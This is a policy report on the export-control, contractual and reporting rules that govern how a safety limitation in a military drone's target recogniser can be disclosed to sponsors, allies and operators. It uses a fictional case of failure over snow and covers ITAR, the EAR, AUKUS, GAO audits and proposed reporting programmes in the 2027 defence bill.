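Statements B to E must give a reason. According to the Defense Technical Information Center's *Guide to Marking Documents* (2023), "test and evaluation" is a valid reason for B or E. Neither audience includes contractors, so a report marked this way would reach a second company whose drone uses the same recogniser only if the controlling office agreed to send it. According to an older version of the department's rules, the category exists to prevent unfair advantage or disadvantage to the manufacturer, which has little to do with safety. "Vulnerability information" can justify any statement from B to E. In the Center's 2018 wording, it covers non-public information that gives insight into weaknesses of critical infrastructure, including the infrastructure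 the military uses to fight.

None of the restricted letters allows release to a partner country. Officials must approve foreign release separately, and can then add a notice naming the countries that may receive the report. If a report reaches one of the department's information centres without a statement, even by mistake, the centre treats it as E, which restricts it to the department.

Other parts of the instruction favour disclosure. Authors are to put controlled material in a removable annex where possible, so the rest can reach a wider audience. For the snow failure, the main report could explain the kind of error, and the annex could hold the altitudes and release number. Officials also cannot use the instruction to deny information to Congress or to withhold unclassified evaluations of how well military equipment performs, although other rules may allow them to withhold those evaluations.

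Results of contracted fundamental research normally get Distribution Statement A, which allows public release, except in rare cases where they are likely to reveal the performance of a military system. A 30% failure rate over snow in a named product reveals its performance, so the exception probably applies quite often to findings about limitations, even though it may be rare across all defence research.

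### Export control and the research exemption

American export law has two main sets of rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on a munitions list. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mostly cover dual-use items, those with both civil and military uses. A recogniser designed for a military drone would probably fall under ITAR, while one that a farmer could use to count tractors would probably fall under the EAR. The munitions list changes from time to time, and revisions from the State Department (2025) took effect on 15 September that year.

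ITAR controls hardware and "technical data", which includes information required to design, produce, operate, repair, test or modify a military item. It is debatable whether a failure rate is "required" for any of these, but a record that gives the release number, test conditions and types of error is clearly a borderline case. ITAR does not cover general scientific principles or general descriptions of a system. A researcher can therefore tell anyone that recognisers trained without snow tend to do badly over snow, but should assume that the record for release 3.2 is technical data until someone qualified says otherwise.

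The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempt technology that arises from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that a journal does not have to accept the paper. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the researchers must be free to publish without restriction. A sponsor may still review the draft to check that it does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied, or to protect a patent, if this causes only a temporary delay. But researchers lose the exemption if they accept a contract that lets the government refuse permission to publish or that keeps foreign citizens off the project. A general reminder in the contract that export laws exist does not remove the exemption.

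The exemption returns once all the restrictions have expired or the government has lifted them. But it never covers controlled technology that someone gives the team for the research. If a contractor lends its recogniser to a university, the university's general findings about snow might qualify for the exemption, but the contractor's code stays controlled.

ITAR's narrower exemption covers fundamental research at accredited universities in the United States, so a company doing identical work cannot use it. A university loses the exemption by accepting limits on publication or specific government controls on access.

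Under these rules, restricted disclosure involves more legal work than telling everyone, though it is often the more cautious choice. Suppose a university group finds a failure in a dual-use recogniser and decides to warn its foreign users privately, without ever publishing. The EAR covers research results once the researchers decide to keep them restricted, so the group has to check whether it needs a licence, which it would not have had to do if it had put the finding on the internet. It may not need one, because many dual-use technologies can go to friendly countries without a licence.

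Coordinated disclosure may avoid the problem. If the group delays its paper by choice, keeps its right to publish and sets a date, it still intends to publish and can probably keep the exemption. The regulations also treat a manuscript as published when its authors send it to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers, provided they intend to make it public if accepted. A sponsor that wants time to fix a fault should therefore ask for a delay instead of a contractual veto over publication.

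No law has removed the exemption, but universities now face more checks before receiving the money. In January 2026, the Defense Department's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW-Funded Research* announced annual spot checks of awards and barred fundamental research funding for companies on the department's list of Chinese military firms. According to Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*, certain foreign collaborations and co-authorships can affect eligibility under updated criteria that followed on 9 March. The Defense Department's *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026) applies these criteria to proposals already selected for a possible award. The department also ordered some universities to audit their foreign collaborations and report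 by 31 August.

Congress is moving in the same direction. According to the Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, the latest annual defence act extends a ban on funding when a researcher receives support from certain listed foreign institutions. Mayer Brown reports that legislators also considered making universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any work for certain foreign bodies, but the proposal did not become law. All these measures concern who researchers work with, but a university that wants to stay eligible for funding may become more cautious about telling foreigners anything, including that a system is unsafe.

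### Foreign colleagues and the Roth case

Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's country. Showing someone a screen or explaining a result aloud can count as a release. US permanent residents are not treated as foreign. For foreign nationals, the EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while ITAR counts every country where they hold or have held citizenship. An engineer who was born in Iran and is now a British citizen may therefore be treated as British under the EAR and as both British and Iranian under ITAR.

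J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, is the best-known example of what can go wrong. The Sixth Circuit described the facts in its ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Roth* (2011). In 2004 the Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies to develop plasma actuators, devices that could help control the flight of small military drones. Roth had a minority stake in the company and worked on the project as a consultant. In the project's second phase, he signed a subcontract acknowledging that export controls applied.

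Roth proposed two graduate assistants, an American and a Chinese national, Xin Dai. The company objected to Dai's involvement, so the American worked with the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. This separation broke down when Dai began to receive the project's weekly reports. Dai also worked with the Force Stand, a rig for testing the actuators, and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to it. When Roth proposed replacing Dai with Nourgostar, the university's export control officer looked into the project. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned Roth not to take any of it on an upcoming trip to China.

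He took a weekly report on paper, more reports on a flash drive, and a laptop containing a related proposal with controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files on the trip. He also had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account. In September 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of illegal export. He received a four-year prison sentence in 2009.

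On appeal, Roth argued that the data was not yet military because the team was going to test the actuators on a commercial aircraft first. The court disagreed, holding that export controls apply at every stage of a project whose final aim is a military item, and that they covered the test rig as well as the data. Roth also argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the munitions list. The court held that it was enough for him to know that his conduct was unlawful. He would not have met this standard if he had made an honest mistake or believed in good faith that the export was legal.

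Nobody in the case was trying to warn anyone, so the court did not decide whether a safety motive would be a defence. Under its reasoning, though, someone who knowingly sent a warning containing controlled information without a licence would be breaking the law, because liability depends on what the sender knew rather than on their motive. The court's ruling on early-stage work also means that a university group cannot assume it is free to share a failure found in a wind tunnel or on recorded video just because no weapon exists yet.

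Universities now teach the Roth case in export control training. Many also use technology control plans, which list who may see controlled data and how the laboratory will keep it from others. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the case, because research security rules were multiplying anyway and Tennessee already had an officer who gave the right advice. The failure was mainly that a senior professor could ignore her and that the only safeguard against a student seeing the data was an informal division of labour.

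### Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union controls dual-use exports through Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021. Emailing controlled technology out of the EU counts as an export, as does uploading it to a server that people outside the EU can read. The regulation exempts information in the public domain, the minimum needed for a patent application, and basic scientific research. "Basic" means work that seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and is not mainly directed at a practical goal.

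Under the US rules, applied work can qualify if researchers are free to publish it. The European rule depends instead on the purpose of the research. A project to make a drone recognise lorries in snow has a practical goal, so it would be hard to classify as basic research even if every result was going into an open journal. A plan to publish also doesn't make information public in advance, so an authority can require a licence for publication itself, as the Dutch government did with influenza research in 2012.

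The EU has no general deemed-export rule. However, its controls on technical assistance can cover help given to visitors from outside the EU if the work could be used for certain military purposes or for weapons of mass destruction. Member states license military technology under their own laws, using a common EU list with similar exemptions. The EU updated its dual-use list in November 2025, mainly by adding technologies such as quantum computers, and kept the research exemption.

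Britain inherited the EU's approach and applies a similar exemption for basic research to both military and dual-use technology. Its guidance for academics warns that ordinary activities, such as emailing a colleague abroad or travelling with a laptop, can need a licence. Sharing technology with a foreign colleague inside Britain generally does not need one, unless there is a link to weapons of mass destruction. Instead, the government vets foreign students and researchers in certain sensitive subjects through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. They need a certificate before they apply for a visa, unless they come from an exempt country such as the United States or Australia.

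Australia has moved towards the American model. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 created offences for giving controlled technology to certain foreign people inside Australia, for passing it from one foreign country to another after it has been exported from Australia, and for providing services connected with military items. The offences took effect in September 2024, with penalties from March 2025. The act exempts fundamental research, including applied research, if the results are meant for publication and nobody has restricted them for security or defence reasons. An Australian group loses the exemption if its sponsor can veto publication on security grounds, much as an American group would. If the restriction is purely commercial, only the American group loses its exemption.

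Australia made these changes partly to gain easier access to American technology. Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption* explains that Australian and British legal changes together met the conditions Congress had set. Mondaq's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense and Sensitive Technology Trade* reports that the State Department certified on 15 August 2024 that both countries had comparable controls and had given American companies a matching exemption.

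### What the AUKUS exemption covers

Under the exemption, organisations in Australia, Britain and the United States can exchange many military items and much technical data without an ITAR licence. The original text from the State Department (2024) requires that the transfer take place within the three countries, that both parties be eligible, that the transfer's value not exceed certain limits, and that the item not be on a list of excluded technologies. An American university or company qualifies only if it has registered with the State Department as a defence exporter. A university that relies on the fundamental research exemption may never have registered.

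The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 30 December, reports that more than 700 Australian and British organisations had become authorised users. The State Department compared three months of licence requests for the two countries with its excluded list and found that about 18% would not qualify for the exemption. It processed those in an average of 16.6 days. All three countries keep excluded lists, which do not match exactly. Nothing on the American list obviously covers an ordinary recogniser, but its entries for anti-tamper devices and some missile and drone technology could cover parts of the system around it.

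For safety warnings, the geographical limit matters most. British engineers who receive the snow record generally need American approval before forwarding it to Finland. The final rule added a separate exemption for some transfers of equipment and data in support of the three countries' armed forces abroad, but it does not make allies such as Finland members.

Advice can also need permission, even when nobody hands over a document. A commenter on the rule asked the State Department about a hypothetical case in which Australia's defence department hires an American firm to advise it on a type of classified equipment, using only Australian information. The State Department replied that classified services of this kind fell outside the exemption, and that it regulates the use of American expertise even when nobody transfers technical data. An American engineer who helps a foreign partner understand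 why the partner's own drone failed may be providing a controlled service.

### Whether export control can serve as a disclosure norm

Export control is enforceable, defines who may receive what, and has officials who can approve exceptions, all of which a disclosure norm would need. The AUKUS exemption also shows that governments can relax it for partners they trust. But export control classifies information by technology and recipient, regardless of its relevance to safety. A warning not to rely on a system over snow could be treated the same as instructions for building a better one, if both count as technical data about the same military item.

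Export control can block a warning to the people who most need it. Finnish engineers who fly the recogniser in January are more likely to meet the failure than Australian engineers who fly it over desert, yet it is easier to warn the Australians. Licensing can also delay a warning. American rules aim to settle licence requests for Australia, Britain and Canada within 30 or 45 days, depending on the type, but set no such deadline for Finland. Six weeks is a reasonable time to consider a radar sale, but a test crew could spend those weeks working in front of a vehicle that may not detect them.

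The rules also allow researchers to publish dangerous information. A university team that finds an easy way to make many recognisers mistake an ambulance for a tank can publish it under the fundamental research exemption if the team accepted no restrictions. Publication may still be right, but export law does not require anyone to consider whether it is.

Export control can restrict disclosure but doesn't require it. A team that tells nobody about the snow failure breaks no export rule, even if its silence leads to deaths. Any duty to warn must come from elsewhere, such as the contract, a military safety system or the researcher's conscience. Export control therefore limits how a team can share a finding, but it is a poor guide to whether the team should share it.

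Officials can sometimes avoid the licensing system. The State Department noted that ITAR governs direct commercial sales, not how governments conclude agreements with one another. Stanley-Lockman's 2021 CSET report on military cooperation on AI lists American test and evaluation agreements with eleven countries, including Finland. Under such an agreement, a sponsor may be able to pass on a result when the university that produced it cannot. The sponsor still needs approval under foreign disclosure rules, and somebody has to persuade it to act.

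### An exemption for safety warnings

Software security had a similar problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of military and dual-use items, which each state applies through its own law. In 2013 they added controls on technology connected with "intrusion software", meaning tools that break into computers. Security researchers objected that, under the broad wording, they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. In December 2017 the states exempted vulnerability disclosure and the exchange of information needed to respond to cyber incidents.

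The exemption applies when a researcher reports a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analyses it with them, in order to resolve it. The researcher does not have to ask permission first, but governments keep the right to check that a disclosure qualifies.

An equivalent for autonomous systems might exempt information about a limitation that someone sends, to prevent harm, to the people who operate the system, repair it or have to work near it. A warning to the Finnish institute that the recogniser often misses vehicles over snow, and sometimes labels farm lorries as armoured vehicles, would clearly qualify. The recipients could stop using the recogniser in those conditions straight away, and they would learn little about how to build one.

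Repairs are harder to exempt. A company can usually fix a software flaw from a description and perhaps a short demonstration, because it already has the code. To retrain a recogniser, Finnish engineers would need the trained model, the failing video and probably the training data, which together make up most of the product. If the exemption covered these, a company could export a whole recogniser by calling it a safety notice. If it did not, the partner would learn of the danger but still need a licence to remove it. That would be much better than the present situation, and a safety exemption should probably cover only the warning.

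It is also less clear who should receive the warning than it is for a software vulnerability, which normally has a vendor who can fix it. A limitation in a weapon concerns its operators, nearby allied troops and possibly civilians, and a repair may take months. Every extra recipient also increases the risk that an enemy will find out. An exemption could therefore cover only governments and contractors already in the programme, or forces about to operate alongside the weapon, and require the sender to give the licensing authority a copy. Officials could then check for abuse without delaying the warning.

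Some existing rules come close to allowing safety warnings. The Wassenaar munitions list excludes the minimum technology needed to operate, maintain or repair an item whose export a government has authorised. ITAR exempts basic operating, maintenance and training information for someone who has lawfully received the equipment or is authorised to receive it. A warning about snow could reasonably count as basic operating information, so a country that has bought the drone may be easier to warn than one that is only helping to test it. Regulators could remove much of the doubt by stating in guidance that such warnings qualify.

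A new exemption would be harder to agree on internationally. The 2017 exemption applies to entries on the dual-use list, while many autonomous weapons are on the munitions list. Wassenaar decisions also need consensus, and Russia is a member. The United States could amend its own rules, or the AUKUS countries could start among themselves, though they need an exemption least. Any export exemption would still leave classification and contractual bans in place.

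### The snow failure in a team from three countries

Suppose an American university tests the fictional recogniser under a Pentagon contract. The camera supplier is a British company and an authorised user under the AUKUS exemption. A Finnish institute runs the site where the team flew over snow, and one of the university's doctoral students is an Indian citizen on a student visa. The recogniser was designed for a military drone, so ITAR applies. The contract contains the standard disclosure clause, nobody has determined that the work is fundamental research, and the sponsor has confirmed that the finding is unclassified.

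| What the team wants to share | Recipient | Main obstacle | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full record of the failure | Pentagon sponsor | None in export law | Send it through the channel that the contract specifies |
| Full record | British company | Contract and ITAR | Get written approval, then use the AUKUS exemption if the university is registered and the technology is not excluded |
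| Full record | Finnish institute | Contract and ITAR | Get written approval and check whether the project's export licence covers test results; if not, apply for one or ask the sponsor to use a government agreement |
| Full record | Indian doctoral student | ITAR, even inside the laboratory | Keep the record from the student until a licence covers them |
| One-sentence warning not to rely on labels over snow | Finnish institute | Contract, and possibly ITAR | Ask the sponsor for urgent approval and the export control office for a written view on whether it is technical data |
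| Trained model and failing video | British or Finnish engineers | Contract, ITAR and the developer's ownership rights | Treat it as a transfer of the recogniser itself |
| Finnish flight logs containing the recogniser's outputs | British company | US and Finnish controls | Send the weather data separately, and get any approvals needed for the rest |
| Paper on a similar failure in a public model, using public images | Anyone | None, if it is a separate project without restrictions | Publish it, leaving out the recogniser and its results |

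## Reporting to the sponsor and to the forces that will use the system

The American university in the three-country team can send the Pentagon sponsor its full record of the snow failure without an export licence. From the sponsor, the finding has to go through several offices to reach the people who will fly the drone. They will learn of it before winter only if each office passes it on, whether or not it is required to.

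### Who has to tell whom

Between scheduled reports, federal grant rules require American researchers working on a grant to tell the agency about a problem only if it will materially impair their ability to meet the award's objectives. The team must therefore report that the snow flights have fallen three months behind. But if the flights take place on time and show that the recogniser labels farm lorries as armoured vehicles, the research is still meeting its objectives, and the team can wait until the next scheduled report to disclose the errors.

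A federal procurement clause dating from 2019 requires many contractors to report serious defects in widely used parts to GIDEP, a database that government and industry share. The clause covers only parts that do not conform to the contract, so it would not cover a recogniser that fails in snow if the contract never mentions snow. A sponsor that wants to hear about such limitations therefore needs a separate contract term. For example, the team could agree to report within five days any behaviour that might injure someone, whether or not it breaches the specification.

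The programme office, which manages development and purchase, keeps the hazard log and decides which risks to accept and which to refer to senior officials. It also has to warn the troops who take part in trials. In the US Army, soldiers may not handle equipment in a test until Army testers have issued a safety release, which lists known hazards and restrictions on use. This is one of the few rules that require operators to be told about a system's limitations. But the release is meant mainly to protect the soldiers in the trial, so it might omit a fault that endangers civilians.

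Before a major programme enters full production, the Pentagon's independent testing office must tell the Defense Secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. The office, which lost about half its staff in 2025, concentrates on large programmes, so it is unlikely to assess a university prototype.

Directive 3000.09 adds two senior reviews for certain autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding. For the second, the programme office has to show that commanders and operators will have the training to understand the weapon's limitations, so it has a strong reason to find out what those limitations are. But the directive binds the department's own organisations and does not directly oblige a university or a subcontractor to tell the reviewers anything. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior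 review, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised ones that defend a ship or base against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. If the recogniser only suggests labels and an operator picks the target, it would probably never undergo senior review.

Lawyers also review new weapons in a separate process. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a member, and the United States, which is not, requires legal reviews under its own policy. If test flights showed that a weapon might attack farm lorries over snow, a lawyer would want to know, because its use might be lawful over grass but doubtful over snow. But Article 36 does not specify what test evidence developers must supply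 or require states to publish their conclusions. The duty to report is much clearer after something has gone wrong. US policy requires troops and contractors to report incidents that may involve a violation of the law of war. That could cover an attack on a farm lorry, but not the earlier test results that showed the risk.

Operators also need a way to report back. American units can file deficiency reports on faulty equipment and hazard reports on dangerous conditions. These work well for a cracked rotor, which a mechanic can photograph and return. A wrong label on a screen is harder to report because it disappears in a second or two, and the operator may not know that it was wrong.

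Britain's main policy, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI (JSP 936), applies to AI across defence, including the planning tools and unarmed vehicles that the American directive leaves out. Each major part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Teams must manage risks throughout a system's life and refer more serious ones to more senior people, and those who work with a system must have an appropriate understanding of it. A British official who learns of the snow failure therefore knows whom to tell. But JSP 936 is internal policy, so a company or university must follow it only as far as its contract requires.

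None of these rules deals well with a finding made after the contract has ended. A doctoral student re-analysing old video might discover the pattern over snow a year later. By then the student has no duty to report it and the sponsor may have nobody assigned to the project, even though the drone could be in service.

### What GAO found inside the Pentagon

The US Defense Department's 2022 "Responsible AI" strategy, which StratML reproduces, is broader than the weapons rules and is supposed to cover some of what they miss. Under the strategy, users and developers were to have clear mechanisms "to report potential concerns". It contained 64 lines of effort and left the services and agencies to carry out many of them.

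The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), published on 14 October 2026. According to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the department's records listed 29 of the 64 efforts as unfinished in April 2026. That count is a rough measure of progress because it gives a training course the same weight as a reporting system. The staffing figure is easier to interpret. In February 2026, the division that runs the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

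The council through which the services discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have eased difficulties they had during the gap. For example, while building their own oversight, Air Force officials had trouble finding out what other services were doing. Through such a council, the Navy could learn that its recogniser was trained on the same snowless images as the Air Force's. The council is meeting again, but it still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

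GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department between 12 June and 14 August 2025. They included the five main armed services, Special Operations Command and several agencies, and each answered questions about one use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports how far the ten followed the guidelines:

| Question | Answers from the ten |
| --- | --- |
| Has the organisation set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to? | Nine had |
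| Has it taken steps to establish oversight activities in guidance? | Seven had |
| Do any requirements for this system match the Responsible AI principles? | Four said none did |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six had, four had not |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |

The ten had made more progress on committees than on the systems. The answers about monitoring matter most for limitations, because a fault that testing missed will be found only if somebody compares the system's outputs with what was actually there. "Four had not" is harder to judge, because some of those systems may carry little risk, or nobody may have looked.

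Two of the replies describe practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified networks, where much weapons data is kept. The Air Force said that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. An Air Force tester without that information could report that a recogniser fails over snow but could not check whether its training images included snow.

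GAO cautioned that the survey does not represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably has more. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 74%. The respondents were also describing their own work. The survey is good evidence that some programmes have these gaps, but it provides almost no evidence of how common they are.

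The department agreed to both of GAO's recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to deal with the staff shortage. GAO had found a related weakness in purchasing when it reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies. GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* reports that GAO recommended that all four require their staff to collect and share lessons systematically. The department's January 2026 strategy puts speed first. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers have written to defence officials, concerned that this priority may already have led to faulty operations. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET told Oliverio that responsible AI should be seen as the same thing as AI that works in operations. A commander who wants a drone to find tanks in January needs the record of how it performs in snow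 as much as an ethics officer does.

### The proposals for the 2027 defence bill

In May 2026 a US House subcommittee proposed creating a reporting system by law, in its part of the annual defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities that arise at any stage from development to operation. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), a note by a Washington law firm, says no federal programme yet does this comprehensively.

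According to Wiley Rein's summary of the draft, a "covered AI incident" is an event in which a system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved guardrails, or materially degrades performance. A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could materially affect a mission, compromise integrity, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorised behaviour. The snow failure is a vulnerability under almost any reading. A flight on which the recogniser classified a farm lorry as an armoured vehicle could also be an incident, because harm was foreseeable even though nobody fired. But the last entry in a limitation record, the list of what the team never tested, fits neither definition well, because in an untested condition such as falling snow, nothing has happened yet and nobody knows whether there is a weakness.

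The Senate proposal would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Because it names near misses, an operator's correction of a bad label would itself go into the repository. Under the House wording, the operator would first have to decide whether harm was foreseeable, and a busy one may decide that it was not. The Senate's repository would also preserve old cases for engineers on later programmes, as long as they are allowed to search it. The House draft puts more weight on fixing each problem and circulating lessons.

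It is less clear who would have to report, and Wiley Rein could not tell from the House draft. The draft is more specific about who may report. It would create a process for protected disclosures by members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier. University researchers are not a separate category, so whether they are covered depends on how the department pays them. The table compares that list with existing American laws against reprisals.

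| Who finds the failure | In the House draft's list? | Existing protection from reprisal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone operator in the Army | Yes | Military whistleblower law |
| Engineer in a government laboratory | Yes | Civil service whistleblower law |
| Employee of the recogniser's developer | Yes | Defence contractor whistleblower law |
| University employee on a defence contract or subcontract | Yes | Defence contractor whistleblower law |
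| University employee on a defence grant | Not named | Defence contractor whistleblower law, which also covers grants |
| Doctoral student on a stipend | Unclear | Unclear, since the law protects employees |

The contractor law is narrower than it looks in the table. It protects someone who reports certain kinds of wrongdoing, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A 30% failure rate on a test range might not count as a specific danger until the army plans to use the drone. The report also has to go to a suitable recipient, such as Congress, an inspector general or the official who oversees the contract. A journalist does not qualify.

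The House draft would accept a wider range of reports but offers weaker protection than its title implies. Someone who reports in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". A sponsor could still decline to renew a project because priorities had changed, and the university would find it very hard to prove that the report was the reason. The protection also applies only to contracts, so it would not stop a professor from moving a student to another project.

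Other Senate proposals focus on suppliers. S. 4656 deals with notices from AI contractors, and in October Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill covering companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), these companies would have to report national security incidents, such as model theft, within 72 hours and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. Every 90 days, they would also have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

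Those are firm duties, but the seven days begin only when the company discovers that an issue is material, so a slow internal review delays the deadline. The threshold also excludes nearly every university and most small drone companies. It suits the large general-purpose models that the Pentagon has been buying, but would probably not cover the recogniser.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared that text with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists House documents but no text agreed between the two chambers. The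 definitions above come from the May draft, and later amendments may have changed them.

The same House draft would also order the department to revise Directive 3000.09 so that it extends to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, and sets requirements for testing, auditability and rapid revalidation. This could help the snow record more than an incident programme would, because somebody would have to check the recogniser against those rules before troops used it.

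### What makes people report

A crash taught the aviation industry the value of reporting near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

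The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA's staff remove names and identifying details before a report enters the database. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The scheme now receives about 100,000 reports a year, and NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to the people who can correct them.

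A large number of reports makes it easy to find examples of a problem but does not show how often the problem occurs. Reporting is voluntary, and people who fear a penalty have an extra reason to do it. Pilots therefore have more incentive to report flying at the wrong altitude, which can cost them their licence, than to report a confusing display that broke no rule. If reports about a device double, the device may have become more dangerous, or an airline may have reminded its crews to file reports.

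The US military separates learning from blame by holding two inquiries after a serious air accident. Safety investigators can promise witnesses, including employees of the company that built the equipment, that the services will use their statements only to prevent accidents. A separate accident inquiry gathers its own evidence for discipline, lawsuits, families and the public, and cannot use the confidential statements. In 1984, in *United States v. Weber Aircraft*, the Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's refusal to release such statements under the Freedom of Information Act to makers of ejection equipment, who wanted them for their defense in an injured pilot's lawsuit.

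The split encourages candour by limiting who learns the reasons for an accident. An engineer at another company may see a public report that a drone hit a lorry, but not the operator's admission that everyone had stopped trusting the labels weeks earlier. Inquiries also follow damage or injury. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety counted more than 6,000 mishaps outside combat in the fiscal years 2013 to 2018, but a misread label that hurt nobody would not normally be counted.

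Since June 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Its first data release covered about ten months and included 392 crashes with driver assistance, of which Tesla reported 273, and 130 with automated driving. NHTSA warned against using the numbers to rank companies. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers may hear about a crash only if a customer complains. The data also left out miles driven, so nobody could calculate crash rates from it. In 2025 the agency relaxed the rules, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

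A legal duty does not guarantee a complete report either. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA on its 2023 San Francisco accident described the collision but omitted the dragging of the pedestrian, which revealed the fault. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted submitting a false report.

A scheme for military autonomy could combine compulsory and confidential reporting. Compulsory reports make sense when someone has been hurt or a weapon has engaged the wrong target, since the event is hard to hide and commanders need to know at once. Reporting near misses depends much more on goodwill, so it needs a confidential channel run by someone who does not control the reporter's budget or promotion. Software can also do some of the reporting. If a drone automatically saves the video, the model version and the original label whenever an operator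 overrides it, engineers will learn about errors that nobody had time to write up.

Confidentiality is harder in defence research than in civil aviation. NASA can conceal which airline pilot filed a report because there are many thousands of pilots. If a defence report mentions snow, software release 3.2 and a January trial, everyone in the programme will know it came from one of the six people on the range. Removing those details would protect the reporter but make the report useless to engineers. In a small programme, the better safeguard is probably a rule limiting what managers may do with a report, backed by an outside body that can investigate reprisals.

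### The contractors' objection

Wiley Rein expects that contractors may hesitate to share models in progress if broad reporting rules apply to them. The worry is reasonable. An unfinished recogniser can make thousands of mistakes in one night of testing, and its developers want to see those mistakes because they learn from them. If each one became a government incident recorded against the company, a sensible manager would keep the model in-house until it looked good. Government testers would then see it later, when changes cost more, and competitors with worse models but fewer reports might appear safer. Large numbers of trivial entries would also make the serious ones harder to find.

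These are good reasons to narrow what companies have to report, but the government still needs to hear about serious faults in early models. The vehicle that does not stop for people lying down, for example, can hurt someone on a test range long before the product is finished. The duty to report could begin when a model leaves the developer's own computers, either to go to testers or to control a machine near people. Until then, the developer would keep its ordinary logs, and it would hand over a summary of unresolved limitations with the model. One entry in that summary, "fails on about 30% of vehicles over snow", would cover all 18 failures.

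The government can also remove much of the penalty for honesty by agreeing not to count an early, accurate report against a company when it awards the next contract. The same agreement could treat concealment as a breach. Defence contractors have had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours for about a decade, and they still share sensitive data with the department. The comparison is only partial, because companies can usually blame a cyber incident on a hostile outsider, while a limitation reflects on their own engineering. A promise that covers only the report itself is therefore unlikely to reassure many companies.

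### How reports die

Fear of losing funding can keep people from reporting a safety limitation. The university group may hope for a second phase, the company may be waiting for a production order, and the programme manager may have promised a demonstration to a general. Any of them can delay a report without lying, by calling the results of test flights in snow preliminary and waiting for better data until after the decision is made. Sometimes people do falsify the record. In January 2001, while the V-22 Osprey was awaiting a decision on full production, the US Marine Corps removed the commander of its Osprey squadron after an allegation that he had told staff to falsify maintenance records. The evidence came from outside the reporting system, in an anonymous letter and a recording.

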